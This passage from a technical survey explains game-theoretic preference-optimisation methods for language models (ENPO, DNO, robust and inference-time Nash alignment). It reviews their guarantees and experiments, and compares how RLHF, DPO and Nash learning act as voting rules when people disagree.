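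Their remedy, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), trains a second policy to find gaps in the data by sampling responses on which the current policy could still differ greatly from other policies that fit the comparisons collected so far. ENPO also rewards each new policy for giving high probability to the previous policy's responses, which stabilises the updates. The total error over T rounds grows roughly as √T, with no exponential dependence on 1/τ. But the proof assumes a finite set of policies, and the algorithm makes on the order of t³ comparisons in round t, or about a million in round 100.

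For language models, Nan and colleagues use DENPO, a simpler version that replaces the search for an explorer with an approximation. The proof does not cover DENPO. The next table shows length-controlled win rates, judged by GPT-4 Turbo and averaged over three training runs. Its top row lists the target gaps that correspond to the four step sizes under the INPO loss above.

| | η = 133 | η = 267 | η = 533 | η = 1,067 |
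|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target gap in log-probability, η/2 | 67 | 133 | 267 | 533 |
| INPO | 45.8% | 44.2% | 39.6% | 26.8% |
| DENPO | 44.3% | 45.5% | 47.5% | 47.9% |

INPO was slightly better at the smallest step size, and DENPO's best result was only two points above INPO's best. They differed more in stability. At the largest step size, INPO fell below the untrained model's 28.6%, which is unsurprising given a target gap of 533 for responses of at most 512 tokens. DENPO changes both the stabilising term and the sampling, so these results don't show how much exploration contributes.

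### When the preference model is wrong

An equilibrium can depend on small majorities that the preference model has estimated badly. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) look for a policy that does well even if an adversary can alter the preferences. The adversary chooses both the opposing policy and the preference table, but the table must stay within a KL divergence of ρ from the estimated one.

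Solving this directly is hard because the worst opponent and the worst table depend on each other. Ahmed and colleagues replace the problem with a game in which the policy, its opponent, the table, and a penalty on changing the table all change at once, using the same kind of extrapolation as optimistic multiplicative weights. For a small set of responses, they prove that the average policy approaches the best worst-case payoff, up to an error that depends on ρ and the minimum penalty.

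They tested the idea on 60 artificial prompts, each with three responses whose majority preferences formed a cycle. In each cycle, one majority was between 51.5% and 54%, and the other two were between 75% and 90%. When they trained and evaluated at the same ρ, the robust policy had a higher worst-case payoff than an ordinary equilibrium policy on all 60 prompts. The average gain was 0.016 at ρ = 0.1 and 0.049 at ρ = 0.4. When the preferences could change only slightly, the policy trained at ρ = 0.4 was too cautious and did worse on average than the ordinary one.

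Ahmed and colleagues' claim that the adversary cannot erase the two large majorities holds only for small ρ. Reducing a 75% majority to an even split requires a divergence of 0.14, so an adversary with a budget of 0.2 or 0.4 can do it. The larger gains therefore reflect protection against big changes in opinion as well as errors in close comparisons.

Ahmed and colleagues compared an approximate version of their robust method with Nash-MD-PG by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarise Reddit posts. Three outside AI judges each compared the summaries at two values of ρ used in training. They preferred the robust policy's summaries in five of the six tests, with win rates of 58% to 73%, and the sixth was a tie at 49%. Ahmed and colleagues state that none of their experiments verifies the theoretical guarantee.

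PairRM, the pairwise model that supplied the training preferences, departed little from Bradley–Terry. Only 1.4% of triples of real summaries formed cycles, and the closest Bradley–Terry fit was off by 3.1 percentage points per pair on average. Using a pointwise reward model in its place would have lost little on this task, so most of the benefit probably comes from preparing for other judges.

### Finding an equilibrium without training

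Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, leave the model unchanged and solve a small game for each prompt. Their Best-of-Nash method samples N responses, has a preference model compare every pair, calculates the equilibrium among the N responses by linear programming, and draws the answer from that equilibrium. With 64 responses, this takes 2,016 comparisons per prompt.

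A second method replaces the linear program with repeated optimistic updates, which are faster for large N, and returns the average of the resulting policies. Averaging takes little compute here because each policy is a list of N probabilities.

For both methods, the duality gap is at most a small constant times e · C, where e is the preference model's typical error on pairs from the original model and C measures how well the original model covers the possible responses. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. C equals one divided by the probability of the rarest response, because the maximum that defines C is reached by a policy that always gives that response. With ten equally likely responses and an error of 0.01, the bound for Best-of-Nash is 0.3. For free text, C is so large that the bound is uninformative, since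 the gap can never exceed 1.

The experiments used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and 100 prompts from each of three datasets. An AI judge compared the answers with the datasets' reference answers.

| | TL;DR | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single response | 62.9% | 44.1% | 23.9% |
| Best-of-Nash | 73.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% |
| Optimistic updates | 73.1% | 67.8% | 46.7% |

On TL;DR, both methods roughly matched a version of the model fine-tuned with DPO. Choosing among 64 responses could account for much of the gain over a single response, even without an equilibrium. Selecting only from the model's own samples cannot produce a good answer that the model almost never writes. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that such cases still require fine-tuning.

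## DNO: self-play as repeated supervised training

SPPO and INPO turn each self-play update into a regression with squared errors. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) does the same with cross-entropy, the loss used for reward models and DPO. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) designed it to run in a few large rounds. In each round the model answers a whole set of prompts, an annotator judges the answers, and ordinary supervised training produces the next model.

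### The theoretical algorithm

Fix one prompt. In round t, the reward of a response is its average win rate against the current policy:

r_t(y) = P(y ≻ π_t).

The next policy should earn a high reward without moving far from the current one, so it maximises

P(π ≻ π_t) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_t).

The current policy takes the place of the reference policy here. The paper writes η for τ, which is the inverse of the step size η in SPO's update. The solution has the usual exponential form,

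π*_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(r_t(y)/τ) / Z_t,

and is the same update that SPO uses. As in DPO, solving for the reward and taking the difference between two responses cancels Z_t:

r_t(y) − r_t(y') = τ · h_t(y, y').

Here h_t is the log-ratio gap from the IPO loss, measured from π_t instead of the original reference policy. DNO passes both sides through the logistic function. The left side becomes a target, z = σ(r_t(y) − r_t(y')), and the right side becomes the model's prediction, ẑ = σ(τ · h_t(y, y')). The loss for the pair is

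−z · log ẑ − (1 − z) · log(1 − ẑ),

which is lowest when ẑ = z. If y wins 75% of its comparisons with the policy's responses and y' wins 25%, the target is σ(0.5) = 0.62. At τ = 0.1 the loss is then lowest at a log-ratio gap of 5, and a larger gap raises it again, as in IPO.

The logistic function does not bring back the Bradley–Terry assumption, because z is not the probability that annotators prefer y to y'. If both responses win equally often against the current policy, z is one half even if everyone prefers y to y'.

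The equation holds for every pair of responses, whatever their source, so DNO can train on responses from a stronger model as well as the policy's own. PPO has to sample from the policy during training, and INPO can use single labels only when both responses come from the current policy. But DNO needs an estimate of each response's win rate, which takes many comparisons.

### What the guarantees cover

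Rosset and colleagues use SPO's regret argument to show that, with exact updates, the average of all the policies approaches an equilibrium. They expect errors in the individual updates to add to the distance from the equilibrium, but do not prove it. They also describe a version that mixes in the reference policy, as Nash-MD does, to make the final policy converge, but they do not use it in their experiments.

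The guarantee of improvement over the previous policy rests on the same argument as IPO's limit on the KL divergence. The current policy has an objective value of 1/2, and the ideal update must do at least as well, which gives

P(π*_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ 1/2 + τ · KL(π*_{t+1} ‖ π_t).

Rosset and colleagues call this monotonic improvement, but it applies only to consecutive policies. In the rock-paper-scissors example from the previous section, each policy beats the one before it, yet after twelve updates the policy wins only 46% of comparisons with the starting policy. The bound also doesn't imply that the model will eventually match a fixed teacher.

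The finite-sample bound concerns how closely one round of training on N pairs approaches the ideal update. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared total variation distance between the learned policy and the ideal one, averaged over prompts, is at most a constant times

C_t · R² · log(|Π|/δ) / N.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses. |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, and R is the largest log-ratio, in either direction, between any of them and the current policy. C_t measures coverage and is large if the training pairs provide little information about the responses that the learned and ideal policies would give. This is a reason to sample pairs from the current policy even though the loss does not require it.

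The proof assumes that the ideal update is among the available policies and that R is finite. A neural network may not be able to represent the ideal update, and R can be large. Changing the probability of each token in a 200-token response by 10% shifts the log-ratio by about 20, so R² is already about 400.

### The practical version, DNO-Prct

Estimating exact win rates is too expensive, so the experiments use a simpler algorithm, DNO-Prct. GPT-4 Turbo serves as both the teacher, which supplies a strong answer to each prompt, and the annotator. The model in training is the student. Each round has six steps:

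1. The student writes five responses to each prompt in a new batch.
2. The teacher's response joins them, making six candidates.
3. The annotator sees all six together and scores each from 0 to 6. The rubric adds a point for each of six criteria, beginning with whether the text is an answer at all and ending with expert, concise writing.
4. Responses with a score of 5 or 6 can serve as preferred responses. Each forms a pair with every candidate that scored at least two points lower, or one point lower if the preferred response is the student's.
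5. The student trains on these pairs for at most one pass with the DPO loss, using its own state at the start of the round as the reference policy. The data also include some pairs from earlier rounds, up to 30% of those from the last round and 15% from the one before.
6. The trained student becomes the new current policy and the new reference.

Suppose the teacher's response scores 5 and the student's five responses score 6, 4, 4, 3 and 2. The teacher's response is paired with the two lowest-scoring responses, and the student's best response is paired with all five others. One of these seven pairs trains the student to prefer its own response to the teacher's.

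After the last round, DNO-Prct returns the policy that did best on validation data, not the average that the convergence guarantee requires.

Resetting the reference policy lets changes accumulate, because nothing then keeps the trained policy close to the original model. If the rewards stayed fixed, T exact updates would multiply each response's probability by exp(T · r(y)/τ), up to normalisation. Three rounds at τ = 0.1 would therefore move the policy as far as one round at τ ≈ 0.033.

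### A target of 0.73 that becomes 1

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the difference between two of them is at most 1 and the target z is at most σ(1) ≈ 0.73. The DPO loss sets the target to 1 instead, so the loss keeps falling however large the log-ratio gap becomes, which is the problem IPO was meant to solve. With a target of 0.73 and τ = 0.1, training would stop widening the gap at 10.

Rosset and colleagues justify the change by rescaling. The ideal update depends only on the ratio of the rewards to τ, so multiplying both by the same constant c leaves it unchanged but moves the target to σ(c · [r_t(y) − r_t(y')]). With c = 10, a win-rate difference of 0.5 gives a target of σ(5) ≈ 0.993.

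The rescaling weakens the finite-sample bound because a constant in the bound's proof becomes (1 + e^c)², which is about 14 at c = 1 and nearly 500 million at c = 10. Keeping only pairs with a large margin helps, because c can be smaller when the win rates differ more.

Rosset and colleagues therefore expected the rescaled coefficient to be larger than the original τ. In their experiments they set it to 0.05 or 0.1, the usual range for DPO. If c is 10, this corresponds to an original τ of 0.005 or 0.01. The ideal update for a win-rate difference of 0.5 would then have a log-ratio gap of 100 or 50, so large that the current policy would barely restrain the update.

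The experiments add another approximation because they rank responses by rubric scores instead of the pairwise win rates used in the published algorithm. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) points out that a large gap in rubric scores is not a calibrated measure of the gap in win rate.

### The original experiments

Rosset and colleagues started from Orca-2.5, a fine-tuned version of the seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. They divided UltraFeedback's roughly 60,000 prompts into three parts, one per round. The table shows AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

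| Training | Length-controlled | Raw | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.8% | 7.0% | 1,174 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | 11.6% | 8.0% | 1,420 |
| Offline DPO | 19.5% | 18.2% | 1,884 |
| Teacher's response always preferred | 16.2% | 16.1% | 1,922 |
| DNO, only pairs that the teacher's response won | 21.6% | 19.2% | 1,795 |
| DNO, pairs from all rounds used at once | 18.6% | 18.3% | 1,907 |
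| DNO | 22.6% | 25.0% | 2,228 |

The fourth row is a version of SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which skips the annotator and assumes the teacher's response is always better. By the third round, that assumption was often wrong. In 64% of DNO's new pairs, the annotator scored a student response above the teacher's, although the smaller margin for student responses inflates this share.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the student must be able to learn from pairs in which it beats the teacher. The raw win rates support this, since DNO reached 25.0%, compared with 19.2% when the teacher's response won every pair, but the difference is only one point after length control. Offline DPO also achieved about three quarters of DNO's length-controlled gain.

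The best evidence for working in rounds is the second-to-last row, for which Rosset and colleagues pooled the pairs from three rounds of DNO and trained the starting model on them in a single pass. The length-controlled win rate was four points lower than with separate rounds, so the order of training and the changing reference seem to matter as well as the data.

A separate test supported the margin rule. Offline DPO reached a win rate of 11.6% when trained on the 42,000 large-margin pairs, compared with 9.6% when trained on all 63,000 pairs.

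The best-known result, a length-controlled win rate of 33.1%, comes from a larger run with 600,000 prompts and six rounds. The abstract describes this as a rise from 7% to 33%, but 7% is the starting model's raw win rate. Its length-controlled win rate was 10.8%, so the gain is 22 points, not 26. The starting model was also an early checkpoint, and two more passes of ordinary fine-tuning raised its length-controlled win rate to 15.9% without any preference data.

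Other tests showed smaller gains, and some showed losses. On MT-Bench, where a judge scores each answer from 1 to 10, the model's score rose only from 6.88 to 6.97 in the larger run. In the smaller run, accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell from 63.5% to 54.2%, although the average over six reasoning and knowledge tests rose slightly.

Scoring responses with GPT-4 was the largest expense in the larger run, at about $34,000 per round. Sampling cost about $6,000 per round, and training cost less than that.

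### The 2026 re-implementation

Tsai and colleagues at Synopsys, a chip-design software company, rebuilt DNO-Prct from its published description. They ran the experiments in 2024 and published them in November 2026. The student models were Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, and GPT-4o was the teacher and annotator. The next table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o, with GPT-4o as the judge. The last column comes from runs in which a larger open-weight model from the student's family did the scoring.

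| Student | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, open-weight annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 45.3% | 40.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 9.9% | 13.6% | 18.4% | 16.3% |

The trained Llama model scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which reached 41.4% on the same test. Offline DPO reached 37.0% with the smaller Llama and 7.1% with Mistral.

The small Llama kept 62% of its gain when Llama 3.1 70B was the annotator, and Mistral kept 82% of its gain when Mistral Large was. Against an older version of GPT-4, Llama kept only 45%. Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the teacher responses in these runs, so the results show only that an open-weight model can do the scoring.

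The gains came with much longer answers. Llama's average length rose from 2,237 to 3,786 characters and Mistral's from 1,375 to 7,506.

Tsai and colleagues then removed parts of the method, in separate Llama runs with somewhat different settings.

| Version | Length-controlled | Raw | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No teacher responses | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
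| Teacher's response always preferred | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the teacher's response won | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Every change lowered the length-controlled win rate by 6 to 9 points. The version without earlier pairs started from a different checkpoint, and its win rate was 9.9 points lower than that of a run from the same checkpoint.

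The raw win rates show a different pattern, with three of the four changes moving them by less than one point. Length control usually lowers the score of a model that writes long answers, but here it raised the score of the version with the longest answers. Tsai and colleagues caution that they have not validated the adjustment for answers of this length. The raw win rate did fall by 3.2 points when training used only pairs that the teacher's response won, and dropping earlier pairs lowered it by 3.5 points in the comparison from the same checkpoint.

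The theory suggests that a larger margin should improve the approximation, but the margin had little effect. In another set of runs, Tsai and colleagues raised the minimum margin from one point to five, which cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. Length-controlled win rates stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%.

Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs. Switching between the two learning rates they tried changed the win rate against the older GPT-4 by 5 to 10 points, about as much as removing a component changed the results against GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the teacher, the annotator, an opponent and the judge, and a judge may favour answers that resemble its own. The study used no human judges and did not test cyclic preferences.

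### How much of the game remains

DNO-Prct trains with the DPO loss on pairs chosen by score. If each response has a fixed score, the highest-scoring one is a Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium policy always produces it, just as a reward-maximising policy would. On this view, DNO-Prct is DPO repeated on fresh responses, with a teacher's answers added, and game theory isn't needed to describe it.

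Rosset and colleagues, who developed DNO-Prct, concede part of this when they describe it as an iterative version of DPO, chosen for its simplicity. In *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) call it an online version of DPO. The scoring prompt also has the annotator score each answer separately, on criteria such as correctness that do not depend on the other candidates.

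One possible reply is that the annotator sees all the candidates at once. Rosset and colleagues call GPT-4 a best-effort general preference model for this reason, and Girrbach and colleagues note that showing responses together can reduce the problems of single ratings. There is some evidence that each score depends on the other candidates shown. In the third round of the original experiments, the teacher's responses averaged 4.59 in the full DNO run and 4.87 in the run that kept only pairs the teacher won. The teacher's responses did not change between runs, and the prompts were probably the same, since the prompt counts match. The scores most likely differed because the teacher's responses were shown beside different student responses.

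However, relative scores still rank the responses within each set of six candidates, so they cannot express a cycle there. They can also disagree with direct comparisons, a problem that *TrustJudge* (2025) calls score-comparison inconsistency. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), AI judges are often inconsistent on the comparisons that matter least for recovering a ranking. Dropping close pairs may therefore do little harm, but it also removes many of the cases in which a general preference function would differ from a score.

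In DNO's theory, each response gets a single number in every round. This number is the response's win rate against the current policy, so it changes as the policy does, and that makes the method a game. Repeated DPO can also have this property if the labels come from real pairwise comparisons.

To see why, suppose both responses in each pair come from π_t, which is also the reference policy. With unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry rewards fitted by DPO satisfy

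P(y ≻ π_t) = Σ π_t(y') · σ(r(y) − r(y')).

When the rewards are close together, σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4, so r(y) ≈ 4 · P(y ≻ π_t) plus a constant. DPO at τ = 0.4 then makes nearly the same update as theoretical DNO at τ = 0.1. In the cycle with two-thirds majorities, if the policy answers A, B and C with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the approximation gives reward gaps within about 2% of the exact ones.

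At an equilibrium that gives every response positive probability, each response wins half the time against the policy. The fitted rewards are then all equal, and DPO leaves the policy unchanged. So the equilibrium can be a fixed point of repeated DPO even though each round fits a pointwise reward. Repeated DPO can still circle the equilibrium without reaching it, as the current policy in SPO does.

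This supports the claim by Rosset and colleagues that a carefully designed iterative DPO could approach an equilibrium, but only for an annotator whose judgements depend on the opponent. The rubric's judgements mostly don't. The teacher's answers also change the opponent, because a response's win rate is estimated from a pool of five student responses and one teacher response, rather than against the student alone.

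The experiments also give little evidence that self-play produced the gains. When Tsai and colleagues sampled only one student response per prompt, the data contained no comparisons between the student's own answers, only comparisons with the teacher's. The length-controlled win rate was 44.9%, against 43.9% with five samples. Removing the teacher's answers lowered the win rate to 37.0%. These are single runs, but they suggest that DNO-Prct is better described as repeated DPO with help from a teacher than as a search for an equilibrium.

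In INPO's original experiments, labels from a pairwise preference model led to higher win rates than labels from a reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds with each kind of label. For iterative DPO, the pairwise model raised the length-controlled win rate only from 28.3% to 28.5%, but it raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical problems, from 24.2% to 29.6%. For INPO, the two rates rose from 37.6% to 42.6% and from 34.7% to 37.8%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to moving beyond Bradley–Terry. They also cite earlier work in which pairwise models picked the better response more accurately than reward models, and that accuracy could produce the same gains even if the preferences contained no cycles.

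## Which response each method favours when people disagree

Suppose 60% of people rank three responses to a prompt in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, so it is the Condorcet winner. But B has a higher average win rate against the other two responses, 70% to A's 60%, because everyone prefers it to C.

The Borda count also puts B ahead. It gives a response two points for each person who ranks it first and one for each who ranks it second. With five people, B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2.

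An alignment method is also a voting rule, since it turns people's preferences into a probability for each response.

### The winner under each method

The table applies the formulas from earlier sections to this example. The reference policy gives the three responses equal probability, and every pair is equally common in the data.

| Method | A, τ = 0.1 | B, τ = 0.1 | C, τ = 0.1 | Favourite at τ = 0.01 |
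|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | 0.05 | 0.95 | below 0.001 | B, above 0.999 |
| IPO | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.02 | B, 0.999 |
| Nash-MD and other equilibrium methods | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.05 | A, above 0.999 |

RLHF, DPO and IPO favour B because they rank responses by average win rate, while the equilibrium methods favour A because no other response beats it.

On split pairs, A gets a good label in 60% of its comparisons, B in 70% and C in 20%, so KTO with equal weights raises both A and B and lowers C. It initially pushes B up twice as strongly as A, because B's share of good labels is twice as far above one half. With z0 fixed at 0 and τ = 0.1, the expected loss is lowest when C has zero probability and B is about twice as likely as A.

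The same rankings could lead to a different result with real thumbs-up data. If people approve only of their favourite, A gets 60% good labels and B gets 40%, so KTO raises only A. If they approve of their top two, B gets 100% and A still gets 60%.

B's lead under the first three methods depends on how often the comparison policy produces C. A's win rate is 10 points higher than B's when the opposing response is A or B, but 40 points lower when it is C. B therefore has the higher average win rate only if the policy produces C more than 20% of the time.

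A second round of DPO can reverse the result of the first, because the first makes C rare. After one round at τ = 0.1, the policy answers B 95% of the time and almost never answers C. If developers collect new comparisons from this policy and use it as the new reference, the next round raises A from 5% to 73%. With fresh data, DPO therefore favours the same answer as the equilibrium objective in this example.

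The favoured response also depends on how developers process the labels. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note that many developers replace the individual judgements on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting a reward model. The fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. A wins two, B one and C none, so ordinary RLHF would then favour A.

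All these results assume that the model can score each response independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that a reward model restricted to a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second.

### The case for each answer

Suppose the prompt asks for a joke. Response A is the funniest to 60% of people and offensive to 40%, B is milder, and C is dull.

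The argument for A is that a clear majority prefers it to each alternative. Without C, A would beat B by 60% to 40%. Everyone prefers B to C, so it seems odd that including C should make B the winner. This objection is especially strong for a language model, since C is in the data only because some model happened to write it.

The argument for B is that nobody ranks it last, while 40% of people rank A below a dull joke. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to. They also cite the standard criticism that Borda favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

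Which answer is better depends on how strongly people prefer it, which rankings don't show. Suppose a 60% majority values A at 1, B at x and C at 0, while the other 40% value B at 1 and A at 0. The average utility is 0.6 for A and 0.4 + 0.6x for B, so B is better if x is above one third. The Borda count in effect assumes equal steps between ranks, which makes x one half and favours B. But if x is only 0.2, A is better, by 0.6 to 0.52, even though everyone's rankings are the same.

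### Maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, argue for the equilibrium answer. A lottery here is a probability distribution over responses. Let M(a, b) be the number of people who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. A lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q,

Σ p(a) · M(a, b) · q(b) ≥ 0,

summed over all pairs of responses. So on average, at least as many people prefer the response drawn from p as prefer the one drawn from q. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984.

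In the five-person example, A beats B and C by one vote each, and B beats C by five votes. The only maximal lottery always picks A, regardless of B's large margin over C.

If everyone has a strict preference, M(a, b) is the number of people times (2P(a ≻ b) − 1). Rescaling a game's payoffs and subtracting a constant does not change its equilibria, so a maximal lottery is the same as the equilibrium of Nash learning without a KL penalty. Maura-Rivero and colleagues extend the result to people who are indifferent between two responses, provided they pick each equally often. Annotators who tend to pick the first response shown would break this condition unless developers randomise the order.

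The argument for maximal lotteries rests on their axioms, the general properties that a voting rule satisfies:

- **Condorcet consistency:** if a Condorcet winner exists, the rule always picks it.
- **Clone consistency:** adding an exact copy of one response does not change the chances of the others.
- **Participation:** nobody gets a worse result by voting than by staying away.
- **Reinforcement:** if two separate groups would choose the same lottery, so would the two groups combined.

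Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for ranking three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that the choice between A and B should not depend on people's views of C. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only rule to satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to lotteries.

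The adapted version of independence still allows the choice between A and B to depend on whether C is available. In the three-annotator cycle from earlier, the maximal lottery picks A, B and C equally often. If C is removed, it always picks A, even though the annotators' preferences between A and B are unchanged.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The prompt asked for a favourite colour out of blue, red and green, which correspond to A, B and C in the example. They generated 2,048 comparisons from invented populations, then trained one copy of the model with a reward model and PPO, and another with SPO.

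With the preferences in the example, the PPO model answered red (B) almost every time and the SPO model answered blue (A). When the researchers removed green, both answered blue. With cyclic preferences, the SPO model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the PPO model always answered green, an arbitrary choice. These results confirm the predictions, but finding an equilibrium among three words is much easier than finding one over free text.

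### How much average utility a method can lose

Instead of comparing axioms, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how satisfied people are on average. Each person assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1, and chooses between two responses x and y according to a personal Bradley–Terry model:

P(x ≻ y) = σ(β · (u(x) − u(y))).

Here β measures how closely a person's choices follow their utilities, and is unrelated to the KL penalty. At β = 4.6, people choose a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time.

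A method's distortion is the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the method's own average utility, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half the average utility of the best allowed policy. The next table gives the bounds for unlimited data.

| Method | Without a KL constraint | With a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|
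| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β, at most of order β² | Exponential in β, or unbounded for some ways of sampling pairs |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

At β = 4.6, the exact bound for Nash learning is 2.34, so the method always achieves at least 43% of the best possible average utility. When there are many responses, no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee more.

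Such a guarantee is possible only because people with weak preferences choose inconsistently. Suppose the 60% majority in the example values A at 0.02 and B at 0.01, while the minority values A at 0 and B at 1. B's average utility is then 34 times A's. If everyone always chose their favourite, A would win by 60% to 40%. But at β = 4.6, people in the majority choose A over B only 51% of the time, so A wins just 31% of all comparisons and the equilibrium policy chooses B.

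#### Why the Nash bound holds

The logistic curve is steepest at zero and flattens on both sides. For a utility gap d between 0 and 1, the chance of choosing the better response exceeds one half by at most βd/4, the tangent at zero, and by at least βℓd, where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. The lower limit is the straight line between the curve's values at gaps of 0 and 1. With U for average utility, these limits imply

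P(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ β · [U(x)/4 − ℓ · U(y)].

The same inequality holds for policies, because win rates and utilities are both averages over responses. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Taking the equilibrium policy as x and the best policy as y makes the left side at least zero, so

U(best) / U(equilibrium) ≤ 1/(4ℓ) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

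Gölz and colleagues show that no method can do better by constructing a population in which every response beats every other exactly half the time. A small minority values one special response at 1 and the rest at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and the rest at some small amount. At β = 4.6, the comparisons are evenly split if that amount is 0.01 and the minority is 2.3% of the population. The special response then has 2.34 times the average utility of the others, but a method cannot identify it from the comparisons, and with many responses a guess will usually miss it.

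The guarantee assumes that utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 mean the same thing for different people. It also requires good estimates of every win rate. In the finite-sample version, the number of comparisons for a prompt must be large relative to 1/μ², where μ is the probability of the rarest response. If the rarest response appears once in a thousand samples, the prompt needs well over a million comparisons.

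#### Why RLHF can do worse

The response that RLHF favours beats the comparison policy at least as often as the best response does, but it may lose to the best response directly. To compare the two responses' utilities, Gölz and colleagues have to apply the inequality twice, which squares the factor. At β = 4.6, the guarantee without a KL constraint falls from 43% to 18% of the best possible average utility.

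A KL constraint can make the loss much larger. Suppose 96% of people value response Z at 1, X at 0.22 and Y at 0, while the other 4% value Y at 1 and the others at 0. The comparison policy writes Z 200 times as often as X or Y, so the rewards of X and Y depend mostly on how often they beat Z. At β = 4.6, Y beats Z 4.9% of the time and X beats Z 4.6% of the time, so Y gets a higher reward than X.

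If the reference policy almost never produces Z, the KL constraint prevents the trained policy from moving there, so it has to choose between X and Y. RLHF chooses Y, even though its average utility is 0.04 and X's is 0.21. Nash learning chooses X, which beats Y in 70% of direct comparisons. The gap between the two methods grows exponentially with β. At β = 10, X has about 550 times the average utility of Y in a similar population.

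The example requires a comparison policy very different from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues don't establish how large the distortion can be when the comparisons come from the reference policy itself, which is closer to common practice. So the theorem shows that RLHF can fail badly with mismatched data, but not that it usually fails.

### What the equilibrium leaves out

Individual comparisons show little about how strongly a minority objects. At β = 4.6, a person who values B at 0.5 more than A chooses B 91% of the time. If the gap doubles to 1, this rises only to 99%. In the original example, where choices are firm, the equilibrium policy outputs A whether the 40% who prefer B find A slightly worse or intolerable.

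Shi and colleagues proved that changing the payoff Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) cannot guarantee a policy that matches the spread of opinion. They also showed that a payoff always leads to a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each rival, exactly when Ψ is at least Ψ(1/2) for every majority and below Ψ(1/2) for every minority. Any such payoff leads to A whether 51% or 99% of people prefer it to each rival, so the policy can't reproduce a 60–40 split of opinion.

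This insensitivity helps when there is a Condorcet winner, because the preference model only needs to get the majorities right, not their size. If there is no Condorcet winner, the equilibrium should use only responses in the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat every response outside it. Shi and colleagues prove that, for a continuous Ψ, this also requires Ψ(p) + Ψ(1 − p) to be the same for every p. A preference model that gives inconsistent answers when the two responses swap places can break this condition.

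#### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often write the same answer in slightly different words. Exact copies do not affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can, however close they are. Suppose A is the Condorcet winner against B and C, so the lottery picks it with probability one. If a paraphrase, A', does equally well against B and C, and 50.1% of people prefer A' to A, then A' becomes the Condorcet winner and A's probability falls to zero.

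The switch hardly matters to users, because A and A' give the same answer. If the original equilibrium is unique, close paraphrases barely change the total probability of that answer, because the equilibrium must approach the one for exact copies as the differences shrink.

Near-duplicates can affect reward models more seriously, because they change which answer wins. If the data contain A, B, C and three paraphrases of A, all equally common, C makes up a sixth of the responses. This is below the 20% required for B to win, so the fit now favours A. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that weights each response based on how much of the space of possible responses lies closest to it. Paraphrases then share roughly the weight of one response, but the result depends on how developers measure similarity.

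### Letting users choose among several responses

In the example, a system that shows both A and B can give everyone their favourite. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) study a model that writes k responses and lets the user pick the best. They ask how often the user likes the chosen response at least as much as a rival model's single response.

Extra samples do not help an equilibrium policy that always gives the same response. In the example, every sample is A, so a rival that answers B still wins 40% of the time, however large k is. Cai and Zheng construct populations in which the success rate of Nash learning stays arbitrarily close to one half for every k. The best rate any method can guarantee is k/(k + 1), or 67% with two responses and 90% with nine.

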